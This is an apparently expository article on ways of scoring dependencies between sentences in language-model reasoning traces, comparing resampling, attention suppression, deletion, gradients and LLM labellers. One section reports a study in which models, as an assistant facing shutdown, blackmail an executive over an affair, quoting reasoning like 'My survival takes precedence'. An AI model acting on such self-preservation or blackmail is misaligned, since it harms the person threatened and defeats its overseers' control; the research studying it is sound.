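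The score also depends heavily on the embedding threshold, which the formula uses twice. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would let more rewordings through the filter as "different" replacements, and would make future sentences less likely to count as recurrences. "12 minus 5 is 7" and "12 minus 5 is 8" would probably be close together in any general-purpose embedding, though one is wrong. "So there are 12 pens" and "3 times 4 gives 12" might not be similar enough to count as a match, though they serve the same purpose in the reasoning. Rollout length also affects the score. The program looks for the best match anywhere in the rollout, so a sentence that makes the model write more will also make stock phrases such as "Let me check that again" more likely to appear.

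The model can restate replaced content later, which is perhaps the most serious problem with reading the scores as links. Suppose the model replaces sentence 2 of the pen trace with "The owner gives some pens away", which passes the filter, and then writes "So there are 12 pens" one sentence later. Sentence 4 follows as before, so the link from 2 to 4 scores about zero. The same happens when an idea occurs twice in a trace, because resampling from the second occurrence leaves the first in place, and the model can still use it.

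### Keeping the content out

Macar and colleagues handle returning content by intervening again. They replace a sentence, watch the rollout for anything similar, and resample whenever the content reappears. The number of interventions needed before it stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts from which the content is entirely absent:

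D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(A′ | T<sub>j</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub> for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

The ordinary score conditions on the replacement alone. This one requires every later sentence to differ from S<sub>i</sub> as well.

Their main test is a scenario adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues on AI systems that act against the companies that deploy them. An AI assistant called Alex reads a company's email and learns that the chief technology officer, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their traces often include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". They test whether such sentences cause the blackmail.

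Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a Nemotron Ultra model based on Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The original counterfactual importance was about the same for every category of sentence, but the stricter score differed between categories. Self-preservation sentences stopped reappearing after about one to four interventions, the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a KL divergence of that size would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher.

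The low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for planning. If a rollout never again contains anything like "send Kyle an email making it clear that his affair will be exposed", the model has largely stopped considering blackmail, so it naturally blackmails less. Requiring that content to stay absent comes close to requiring a different outcome. The same isn't true of self-preservation, because a model can easily make the threat without first saying that it wants to survive, so the test could have shown a large effect for those sentences but didn't.

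Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive. The method detects only what the text contributes. If a wish to avoid the shutdown were present in the activations from the moment the model read the emails, removing every sentence that mentions the wish would not remove it from the activations. The experiment also used only one scenario and only traces that ended in blackmail.

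### Replacements the model would write itself

Resampling draws its replacements from the model itself, and *Thought Branches* also tests whether that matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical considerations, at the five most important positions in traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate candidates at the same position and selected those with the target meaning. The inserted sentences mostly had an effect near zero on the final decision. The model's own candidates had larger effects, up to eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing entirely for some targets.

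The immediate reaction in the text differed less. In the blackmail traces, the model changed its plan close to the insertion 67.4% of the time with its own sentences and 62.0% to 64.7% of the time with the others. The gap was clearer in how often it continued as if nothing had been inserted, which was 11.4% of the time with its own sentences and roughly a quarter of the time with the others. Models seem to notice or ignore a sentence they wouldn't have written, and later return to their earlier plan. A link score based on inserting such sentences could therefore be too low.

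A graph that keeps only the strongest links can miss an influence spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers, repeating this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. The hint had slightly changed many choices along the way, including how often the model reconsidered. The token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was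 present. When an influence is spread this thinly, each sentence may score below any reasonable cutoff.

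## Scoring links by hiding or deleting a unit

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and the model can write a replaced idea back in later. Hiding or deleting a unit avoids both problems because the rest of the text stays fixed and the model only processes it. A single forward pass (one run of the model over the text) gives the probability of every token at every position, so it can score a unit's effect on all later units. A trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens needs about 144 passes, so the model processes about 600,000 tokens and generates none.

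An experimenter can put a unit out of the model's reach by blocking attention to it or by deleting its text.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues hide a sentence by blocking attention to it. Each layer of a model runs attention several times in parallel, in components called heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on. To hide sentence 2 of the pen trace, they suppress attention from every later token to that sentence, in all heads of all layers. The remaining weights ordinarily grow so that they still total 1. If a head had given 30% of its weight to the hidden sentence, its other weights would be multiplied by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

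They run the model over the trace normally, then again with sentence i hidden. At each later token t, they compute D<sub>t</sub>, the KL divergence between the two distributions over the next token. The score for the link from sentence i to a later sentence j is the average of the logarithms over the n<sub>j</sub> tokens of sentence j:

score(i → j) = (1/n<sub>j</sub>) Σ<sub>t in j</sub> log D<sub>t</sub>.

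Averaging the logarithms of the token divergences, rather than the divergences themselves, can change which link scores as stronger. Suppose a later sentence has ten tokens. Hiding one earlier sentence produces a divergence of 2.0 at one token and 0.001 at each of the other nine. Hiding a second earlier sentence produces a divergence of 0.05 at all ten. The plain averages are 0.20 and 0.05, so the first link is stronger. The averages of the logarithms are −6.1 and −3.0, so the second link is stronger. In a calculation, the dependence of interest is often concentrated in one number, and taking logarithms reduces the weight of that kind of dependence.

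Wei and colleagues found that the code released with *Thought Anchors* omits the logarithm described in the paper. It is unclear which version produced the published results.

Bogdan and colleagues state that the method assumes that token probabilities capture a sentence's meaning and that hiding a sentence doesn't push the model into behaviour unlike its normal operation. The second assumption is doubtful because models aren't trained on text with a sentence they can't attend to. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that suppression effectively makes the model process information unlike what it normally sees.

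To check the assumptions, Bogdan and colleagues compared the suppression scores with the resampling scores, which don't depend on those assumptions. The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. The mean Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). They consider this substantial because resampling measures total effects and is noisy.

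A correlation of 0.20 is weak support for any particular link. Some of it could come from distance alone, if both scores are higher for sentences that are close together. The correlation could also understate the true agreement, because resampling scores can be negative and KL divergences can't. If the comparison kept the signs of the resampling scores, a sentence that strongly discourages a later one would rank near the bottom by resampling and near the top by KL divergence.

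### Links in the base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues use the suppression scores mainly for a case study of one trace, in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. In sentence 12 it raises the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and concludes in sentence 43 that the answer is 19 bits. After rechecking the arithmetic, it writes in sentence 65, "So, why is there a difference?" In sentence 66 it correctly suggests that leading zeros don't count.

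The suppression matrix has local peaks at 12 → 43, 43 → 65 and 12 → 66, which make up the paper's account of how the model detected and resolved the conflict. Two other peaks link the decimal result to the decision to check it (32 → 46) and to the remark that it "seems correct" (32 → 59).

The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 would be hard to find by resampling because it spans 54 sentences, which give the model many chances to take another route. Repeated wording could also produce a link like this. Sentence 12 contains the words "leading zero", and hiding it may make "leading zeros" less likely in sentence 66 whether or not the model was resolving a discrepancy. The link may well be real, but the score doesn't show whether the model reused the idea or only the wording.

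Sentence 13, where the model decides to convert to decimal, had the largest counterfactual importance in this trace but isn't in any of the five links. This is unsurprising, because hiding sentence 13 leaves the conversion itself in the text, and later sentences can follow from that.

### Deleting the text

Wei and colleagues delete the unit and close up the text around it. Their method, AttriCoT, treats the trace as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each give one variable in terms of the variables that can influence it. Here the question has units x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the model's output has units y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on. An equation needs a number on its left side, so AttriCoT represents each output unit y<sub>t</sub> by the mean log probability of its n<sub>t</sub> tokens:

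L<sub>t</sub> = (1/n<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> log P(token j of y<sub>t</sub> | the text before it).

The equation for that number is linear:

L<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> α<sub>s,t</sub> z(x<sub>s</sub>) + Σ<sub>τ&lt;t</sub> β<sub>τ,t</sub> z(y<sub>τ</sub>) + γ<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>.

Here z is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is deleted, and u<sub>t</sub> stands for outside influences. The coefficient β<sub>τ,t</sub> is the link score from output unit τ to output unit t, and α<sub>s,t</sub> is the score from question unit s. The constant γ<sub>t</sub> should equal the log probability of y<sub>t</sub> when all earlier units are deleted.

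AttriCoT finds the coefficients by experiment. It deletes units, runs a forward pass over what remains, and records L<sub>t</sub> for every surviving output unit. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> (predicted L<sub>t</sub> − measured L<sub>t</sub>)² + λ (Σ|α| + Σ|β|),

where i runs over the original text and all the altered versions that still contain y<sub>t</sub>. The λ term is an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

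The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its activations. Unlike KL divergence, log probability changes only when the probability of the token the model actually wrote changes. Suppose that before the token "7" in sentence 4, the model gives "7" a probability of 0.60, "seven" 0.39, and a third token 0.01. After a deletion, "seven" and the third token swap probabilities. The KL divergence is 1.39, a large change, but the log probability of "7" is unchanged. Wei and colleagues prefer log probability because they are explaining one fixed trace.

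The change in log probability can also be positive or negative. If deleting an earlier wrong answer makes the right one more likely, the score is negative, and the graph can show that the earlier unit made the later one less likely. The KL score can only show that the earlier unit had some effect.

### When the linear model is only a subtraction

By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit once, on its own. Wei and colleagues also set λ to 0 in all their reported experiments, and with both settings the regression has nothing to estimate.

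Take an output unit with P earlier units, and write L(all) for its measured log probability in the original trace and L(−k) for the value with unit k deleted. Writing c<sub>k</sub> for the coefficient of unit k, the linear model requires

L(all) = c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>P</sub> + γ

L(−k) = the same sum without c<sub>k</sub>, for each k from 1 to P.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

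c<sub>k</sub> = L(all) − L(−k).

There are P + 1 unknowns and P + 1 different equations, so the fit is exact. Deleting a later unit can't change the probability of this one, so those runs only repeat the first equation. Each link score is the drop in mean log probability when one unit is missing. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which traces the actions of AI agents back to earlier events, uses the same subtraction as a baseline, without using a causal model, and calls it leave-one-out attribution.

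Simplicity doesn't make the default scores worse, but the structural equations add no information to them. The exact fit also isn't evidence that influences in the trace are additive. Testing this requires deleting several units together.

A second variant, AttriCoT-2x, doubles the number of deletions, with each added deletion removing two units drawn at random from all possible pairs. The linear model predicts that deleting two units lowers the log probability by the sum of their separate drops. When the actual drop differs from that sum, the regression can't fit every deletion exactly, and the scores begin to reflect how units act in combination.

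### Two sentences that state the same fact

Suppose the pen trace says "So there are 12 pens" and then "That's a dozen in all" before reaching "12 minus 5 is 7". These are invented log probabilities for the last sentence:

| Text before "12 minus 5 is 7" | Mean log probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences present | −0.20 | |
| "So there are 12 pens" deleted | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| "That's a dozen in all" deleted | −0.30 | 0.10 |
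| Both deleted | −1.70 | 1.50 |

Leave-one-out gives the two sentences scores of 0.05 and 0.10. With any cutoff above 0.10, neither gets an arrow, so the subtraction appears not to depend on either source of the 12. The linear model predicts a drop of 0.15 when both sentences are missing, but the real drop is ten times as large. Blocking attention to one sentence at a time has the same weakness, because the other sentence is still available.

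Fitting the linear model to all four rows with equal weight raises the scores to about 0.73 and 0.78, so both arrows appear. But the fit is poor, because the model predicts a log probability of +0.14 for the original text, which would mean a probability above 1. A sum of separate contributions can't represent the case where either sentence is enough. Adding a term for "at least one of the two is present" would make this possible, and Wei and colleagues mention such terms as a possible extension.

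AttriCoT-2x will usually miss the pair. A trace with 110 units has 5,995 pairs, and it tests 110 of them, so a given pair has less than a 2% chance of being deleted together. Testing every pair would take about 55 times as many passes, and would still miss a fact that the trace states three times, because one copy would always remain.

Real traces often repeat facts. In the base-16 trace, the number 419,430 appears in sentences 32, 33, 35, 39, 58, 60 and 62. Repetition can make a link's score much smaller than the model's reliance on the fact. It doesn't always hide the link, since 32 → 59 was among the peaks even though sentence 33 repeats the figure from sentence 32.

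Other ways of assigning credit handle repetition differently, though not necessarily better. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* also measures how much each component adds when it first appears. In the pen example, nearly all the credit would go to "So there are 12 pens", because the fact is already available when the second sentence appears. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removes several steps at once to find a core subsequence. It deletes the steps because replacing many of them with other text becomes problematic. Such a search could drop either statement of the 12 but not both, and the remaining one would look essential only because the other was deleted. The paper treats importance as a matter of degree, and analyses only the steps that were easiest to remove and those in the core.

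A near-zero score can therefore mean that a unit is redundant or that the model doesn't use it at all. Deleting a group of units together helps distinguish these cases. Scalena and colleagues find that a model's answer is often fixed at a single step, well before the trace ends, and that the steps after this "commitment boundary" leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping the trace there shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. If each late step had seemed unnecessary only because the others could replace it, deleting them all should have lowered performance. But this test measures only the effect on the final answer, and a late step that the answer doesn't need may still affect the wording of the next step.

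### Testing the rankings with larger deletions

Wei and colleagues plot the results of their deletion test as perturbation curves. The curve for an output unit shows the drop in its mean log probability after the test removes the k earlier units that a method ranks highest,

D<sub>t</sub>(k) = L<sub>t</sub>(all) − L<sub>t</sub>(top k deleted),

as k goes from zero to 20% of the earlier units. (This D<sub>t</sub> is a drop in log probability, not the KL divergence of the suppression method.) Averaging the curves over the output units gives one curve per trace, and the area under it is the method's result (higher is better).

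The test takes a lot of compute. With 5 question units and 100 output units, the link scores take 105 forward passes and the curves take roughly 1,000. So after cutting the reasoning in each trace at blank lines, they merged neighbouring units until at most 100 remained.

The experiments used four small open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B and three distilled from DeepSeek's models (one with 14 billion parameters and two with 8 billion). The questions came from five datasets: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 harder ones), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (1,400 questions across 14 subjects) and ZebraLogic (564 logic puzzles that all four models finished).

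AttriCoT's closest competitor was the KL score from *Thought Anchors*, which Wei and colleagues reimplemented for their own units. Their version deletes the text instead of blocking attention, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of measuring the effect of the same deletions and doesn't test attention suppression itself.

They also asked language models to list the units most important for generating a given one, sometimes with an example taken from AttriCoT's own results. A third competitor was a cheaper method of their own, which zeroes the attention weights in just one layer block and estimates the effect on the output through a small network. On GSM8K, the areas were:

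| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT-2x | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| KL score, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| KL score, no logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| One-block attention, untrained | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
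| One-block attention, trained | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

"DS" marks the distilled models. The standard errors are about 0.6 to 2.2, and the areas are best compared within a column.

The paper's introduction reports gains of "up to 15-30%" over *Thought Anchors* on GSM8K. In the table, the gains for the four models are 18%, 19%, 12% and 3% over the better variant, which takes no logarithm, and 26%, 28%, 19% and 69% over the logarithmic variant. The plain average beats the average logarithm for all four models, most of all for Qwen3-8B, so whether to take a logarithm can matter more than whether to use KL divergence or log probability.

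AttriCoT leads the better variant by 9% to 21% on MATH500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, but on the logic puzzles it ranges from 3.7% ahead to 0.2% behind. AttriCoT-2x, which uses twice as many deletions, helped very little. It gained less than 1% on GSM8K and was slightly worse for two models on MATH500. Because AttriCoT-2x tests so few pairs, these results are weak evidence about how much redundancy the traces contain.

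### Whether the test favours AttriCoT

The test deletes units and measures the drop in log probability, which is also how AttriCoT scores them. When only one unit is deleted (k = 1), the test and the score are the same measurement. The default version's top-ranked unit is the one whose deletion causes the largest drop, so no other method can beat that version at k = 1.

The advantage matters most in short traces. For a unit with ten earlier units, the curve ends at k = 2, so AttriCoT wins half of the tested deletions by construction. With 100 earlier units, the curve runs to k = 20, and single deletions no longer determine the result. In the pen example, a method that ranked the two statements of the 12 first and second would do badly at k = 1 but might do much better than AttriCoT at k = 2. The test therefore partly measures the effect of deleting units together, which leave-one-out scores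 don't include.

This objection applies most to the lead over the KL score, because both methods make the same deletions and only AttriCoT measures their effect in the same units as the test. Plotting the curve in KL divergence might narrow the gap or reverse it, but Wei and colleagues don't report such a curve. The lead over the prompted rankings is harder to explain this way. It is 41% to 131% even against the best prompt for each model, and the KL score also beats every prompt by a wide margin, although it uses a different measure from the test. The match between score and test is a flaw if the result is offered as evidence of faithfulness in general, but not if the aim is only to find which deletions make a given sentence less likely.

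*ICE* (2026) suggests a broader test. It evaluates explanations under several kinds of intervention and compares each result with those for random selections of the same size. Its preliminary extension to reasoning steps has a deletion test and a retention test, in which the model must answer after seeing only a chosen subset of the steps. Retention would treat the redundant pair differently, since keeping either sentence should preserve most of the subtraction's probability. Wei and colleagues' comparison has neither a retention test nor a random ranking, so it shows which method ranks units better but not how far any method is above chance. The *ICE* extension measures changes in the final answer, so scoring links between steps would require adapting it.

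### Patterns in the deletion scores

Wei and colleagues find that the average strength of a link in AttriCoT's matrices falls quickly over the first few steps of separation between units, then levels off into a long tail. On GSM8K, the mean absolute score is 0.226 for DS-Qwen-14B but 0.047 for DS-Qwen3-8B, which writes the longest traces. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures are 0.051 and 0.015. Long traces have more pairs of distant units, and their weak links lower the average. A fixed cutoff would therefore give these models graphs of very different density even if nearby units were equally dependent in both.

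Distance also distorts the apparent influence of late units. When influence is a simple average over all later units, it rises steeply towards the end of many traces, because the last units have only near neighbours after them. Wei and colleagues identify this rise as an artefact and switch to an average that gives nearby units more weight. The steep rise mostly goes away, though influence still increases at the end for two of the models on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic.

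Another measure is the ratio of the average score of the question's units to the average score of all earlier units. The ratio starts high, drops, and then rises to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through the trace. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model first restates the question, then relies on its own reasoning, and later returns to the question to verify an answer. They say they still need to corroborate this.

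Redundancy could also explain the drop. Once the trace has restated the question's facts, deleting them from the question has little effect, even if the model depends on those facts as much as before. In the pen trace, removing the statement about giving away 5 pens from the question would probably leave sentence 4 almost as likely, because sentence 3 repeats it.

### Overwriting a step's activations

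An experimenter can also leave the text alone and change the activations that represent a step. Li and colleagues do this in their comparison of written solutions with models that reason through six internal states. They overwrite the state of step t with zeros, let the later computation proceed, and read out the model's prediction for the correct answer at a later step s. The link score is

W<sub>t,s</sub> = average over problems of (1/L) Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( p<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>(s)</sup> ‖ q<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>(s)</sup> ).

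Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, p<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>(s)</sup> is the distribution for its ℓ-th token when read out at step s without the overwrite, and q<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>(s)</sup> is the distribution with the overwrite.

This score also fills a matrix of earlier and later steps, but its links mean something different from those of the other scores. A link from step 1 to step 2 of the pen trace would show that disturbing step 1 changes the prediction of the answer 7 read out at step 2, but not that step 1 helped produce the words "12 pens". The matrix is also an average over a whole test set, so it describes how a model usually handles its first or fourth step, not the dependencies in any one trace.

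Li and colleagues found that written solutions gave nearly chain-like matrices on GSM8K. At least 60% of the total influence ran between adjacent steps in all three base models they tested, which were GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. If influence were spread evenly over the 15 pairs of steps, adjacent steps would account for a third of it. In the models with internal states, much more influence skipped over intermediate steps, often going straight to the last one.

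The chain-like result may not carry over to long reasoning traces, because the written solutions came from models that had learned from short strings of equations, such as 600\*30/100=180, 600\*10/100=60, 600-240=360. Even in that example, the last equation depends on both earlier results, so a strict chain would leave out one of those dependencies.

The intervention may also work differently in the two kinds of model. A model that reasons internally feeds its last-layer state back in as the next input, so overwriting that state directly affects later steps. In a standard text model, the last-layer state at a position only helps to choose the next token, and later positions don't attend to it. The paper's description doesn't make clear how overwriting a written segment's state affects the segments after it, so its comparison of written and internal reasoning is hard to interpret.

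Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeros are also an unusual state for a model. They tried five alternatives, including substituting the average state and adding random noise. The pattern of which steps mattered most was similar, though weaker disturbances had smaller effects. They ran this check on one of the models that reason internally and counted how often the final answer changed. They didn't run it on the written solutions or the step-to-step matrix.

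## Scoring links from attention, gradients or a reading of the text

Resampling, hiding and deletion all change the trace or the model and measure the effect. Links can also be scored without changing either, by using the model's attention weights or gradients, or by having a language model or a person read the text. These scores usually take fewer resources to produce, but they need more argument to support a claim about what the model depended on.

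### Attention averaged over sentences

Attention weights are a by-product of running the model. For each pair of sentences, Bogdan and colleagues average a head's weights over every pairing of a token in one sentence with a token in the other, which gives one sentence-by-sentence matrix per head. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers of 40 heads, so each trace yields 1,920 matrices.

Averaging over token pairs hides how a head's attention is distributed between two sentences. Suppose sentences 2 and 4 of the pen trace have six tokens each. At one token of sentence 4, a head puts 90% of its attention weight on the "12" in sentence 2, and it puts no other weight between the two sentences. The average over the 36 token pairs is 0.025. A second head that gives every pair a weight of 0.025 has the same average, even though its attention isn't concentrated on the "12".

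Bogdan and colleagues then average down each column of the matrix, which rates how much attention a sentence gets from the rest of the trace. They leave out the few sentences that directly follow it, to focus on distant connections. Some heads spread their long-range attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. To tell these apart, they compute the kurtosis of each head's ratings x,

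kurtosis = mean[(x − x̄)⁴] / (mean[(x − x̄)²])²,

where x̄ is the average rating. The fourth power lets outliers dominate. If a head favours one sentence in 100 and treats the others alike, its kurtosis is about 98. With ten favoured sentences it is about 8, and with fifty it is 1. (A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, which some programs subtract.) In this simple case, the strength of the preference makes no difference. A head that gives one sentence twice the attention of each of the others has the same kurtosis as a head that gives it a hundred times as much.

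Heads with high kurtosis are called receiver heads. To check that they are a stable feature of the model, Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on each half of the problems. The two sets of values correlated at 0.67, so a head that narrows its attention on some problems tends to do so on others.

The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tend to attend most to the same sentences. The average correlation between the ratings of two such heads was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads picked at random, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Some sentences attract attention from heads of all kinds, perhaps because of where they are in the trace.

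Receiver heads attended most to planning, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and very little to calculations. The same three categories ranked highest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads there because the differences were clearer than with 16. In the Qwen model, receiver heads were more common in late layers, and the sentences they attended to most got 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model, which has no reasoning training. Neither pattern appeared in the Llama model.

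### Attention scores and the causal measures

A sentence's receiver-head score correlates weakly with its effect on later sentences measured by resampling. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and 18 of the 20 traces had a positive correlation. The mean correlation with attention-suppression scores was 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28). Both comparisons rate each sentence by its average effect on the distant part of the trace, so they don't test whether attention identifies which later sentence depends on which earlier one. Bogdan and colleagues say that receiver heads are not necessarily suited to that. In the base-16 case study, they use receiver heads to divide the trace into blocks of computation and attention suppression to find the links.

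Position could account for part of even these correlations. Bogdan and colleagues describe two opposing effects. The first is that a fixed total of attention is divided among the favoured sentences. Two favoured sentences early in a trace can each get half of it, but ten later on get a tenth each, which lowers the scores of late sentences. The second is that all the text after a late sentence is fairly close to it, and nearby text attends to it more, which raises its score. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is at most 20 sentences from any later sentence, while sentence 20 can be 100 away.

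The paper acknowledges that there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Its exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated the findings, and it made no correction beyond leaving out the nearest sentences. Resampling effects may also depend on position, so the two measures could agree somewhat even if neither reflected content.

An ablation experiment gives more direct evidence that the heads matter. Bogdan and colleagues took 32 mathematics problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, disabled some of its heads, and ran it 16 times on each. They disabled either the top receiver heads or the same number of other heads in the same layers. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference either way. The accuracies with more heads disabled were:

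| Heads disabled | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads was significant (p = 0.02), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads, and disabling any 512 does a lot of damage. The sentence scores come from the top 16 heads, or the top 64 in the comparison with resampling, and the experiment never disabled so few. It also measured the accuracy of the final answer, and a head might be essential for reasoning but still be a poor indicator of which sentence a later one used.

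### Why an attention weight is not an effect

The weight a head gives to an earlier token says how much of that token's information the head mixes into its output. How much the output then changes also depends on the information itself. In simplified form, a head's output is a weighted sum,

output = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …,

where each v is a list of numbers computed from the activations at an earlier token. Treat each v as a single number and suppose there are two tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.01 and 5. The first token gets nine times the attention but contributes 0.009, against 0.5 from the second. Because the weights have to sum to 1, a head that finds nothing useful must still put its weight somewhere, and it may favour tokens whose values are close to zero.

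Even a large contribution may not affect the output, because another head can cancel it or later layers may not use it. If several heads retrieve the same fact, removing one head's copy may leave the output unchanged.

The attention weight may also point to the wrong sentence. By the upper layers, the activations at "12 pens" in sentence 2 can contain information from sentence 1, and those at a full stop can contain information from the whole sentence before it. A head that attends to sentence 2 may therefore be reading information from sentence 1. Attention suppression doesn't fully separate the two sentences' contributions either, but it at least measures a change in the model's predictions.

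### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly one number changes when another changes slightly. Here the first number is usually the log probability of a later token, and the others are the numbers in an earlier token's embedding, the list that represents the token when it enters the network. If x<sub>s</sub> is the embedding of an earlier token s and L is the log probability of the later one, a common attribution score is

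score(s) = x<sub>s</sub> · ∂L/∂x<sub>s</sub>.

This multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results. The total approximates how far L would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming L changes linearly. A sentence's link score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

The gradient calculation works backwards from one later token and scores every earlier token at once, whereas deletion scores one source against everything after it. Gradients are therefore well suited to tracing a particular answer back. The trace finds the tokens with the most influence on the answer, then the tokens with the most influence on those, and so on, dropping weak links along the way.

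The straight-line assumption fails where the model is very confident. The log probability of a token with probability p changes at a rate of 1 − p as the model's raw score for that token changes. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.999 after "12 minus 5 is", the rate is 0.001, and every earlier token will look nearly irrelevant, even though removing every mention of the 12 might make "7" unlikely. Calculations often end in tokens that the model is almost sure of, so gradient scores can miss the dependencies most obvious to a reader. Taking the gradient of the raw score instead of the log probability removes this problem but keeps the straight-line assumption.

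An informal demonstration from 2026 builds such a graph for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model. The model has to name the capital of the state where Dallas is, a question Anthropic's researchers had earlier used to trace a circuit inside a model. The demonstration combines simple gradient attribution with backward tracing and heavy pruning, and uses almost no information about what the words mean. Its author says the result already resembles a reasoning trajectory, but wonders whether it will be useful for anything beyond visualisation.

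The evidence supports little more than that so far, because the demonstration consists of pictures of a single example, with no deletion test and no comparison with random links. A graph traced backwards from the answer will also always connect to the answer, whatever the model did, and pruning makes almost any graph look tidier.

### Asking a language model for the links

The remaining methods use a second language model to read the trace and decide which earlier steps each step uses, without involving the model that wrote it. The results depend heavily on the second model's instructions.

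Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a problem and a full trace, and asked it to label every sentence and list the earlier sentences that each one directly depends on. (The links discussed in their paper come from their other methods.) They told GPT-4o to be "precise and conservative", but later in the prompt they told it to be as comprehensive as possible and not to forget long-range dependencies. Their examples also include indirect dependencies. If sentence 13 uses sentence 11, and sentence 11 uses sentence 7, GPT-4o is supposed to list both 11 and 7 under sentence 13. In the pen trace, that rule adds an arrow from sentence 1 to sentence 4, although sentence 4 uses only the 12 from sentence 2. The prompt also includes the instruction, "Make sure there is a path from earlier sentences to the final answer."

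In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tell the labeller to list direct dependencies and leave out transitive ones like 1 → 4. The labeller gives each link a confidence between 0 and 1 and omits any below 0.3. Its task is easier because the model that wrote the traces was told to number its steps and cite the facts and earlier steps each one uses.

They sample five traces per problem and keep the links that recur. The weight of a link within one trace is

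0.7 × confidence + 0.3 × word overlap,

where the overlap is the number of words two steps share divided by the number of different words in both. They add up a link's weights over the five traces, divide by five, and drop the link if the result is below 0.3. A link with a confidence of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.2 has a weight of 0.62. If it occurs in two traces, its average is about 0.25 and it disappears, and if it occurs in three, its average is about 0.37 and it stays. A link found in only one trace can't survive, since its average is at most 0.2.

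This consensus graph works well as a plan for writing a new and better trace. It would be misleading as an explanation of one trace, because averaging removes dependencies peculiar to that trace. The overlap term also raises the score of steps that repeat each other's words, whether or not one uses the other. Ling and colleagues warn that the five traces can share a mistake, so consensus doesn't guarantee correctness.

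*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* shows its labeller, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only the problem and two steps at a time. The prompt makes "none" the default and requires it whenever a relation is unclear, weak or indirect. But the strength scale reserves scores of 1 to 3 for weak indirect relations, and one link type covers comments that relate to an earlier step "even indirectly".

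The labeller can't see the steps in between, so it can't reliably separate direct links from indirect ones. Shown only "Three boxes hold four pens each" and "12 minus 5 is 7", it could reasonably decide that the first supplies background for the second. A high cutoff would also remove the steps that combine several results, because a score of 9 or 10 means that the later step follows from the earlier one alone. Sentence 4, for example, draws on both sentence 2 and sentence 3, so neither link should score above 8.

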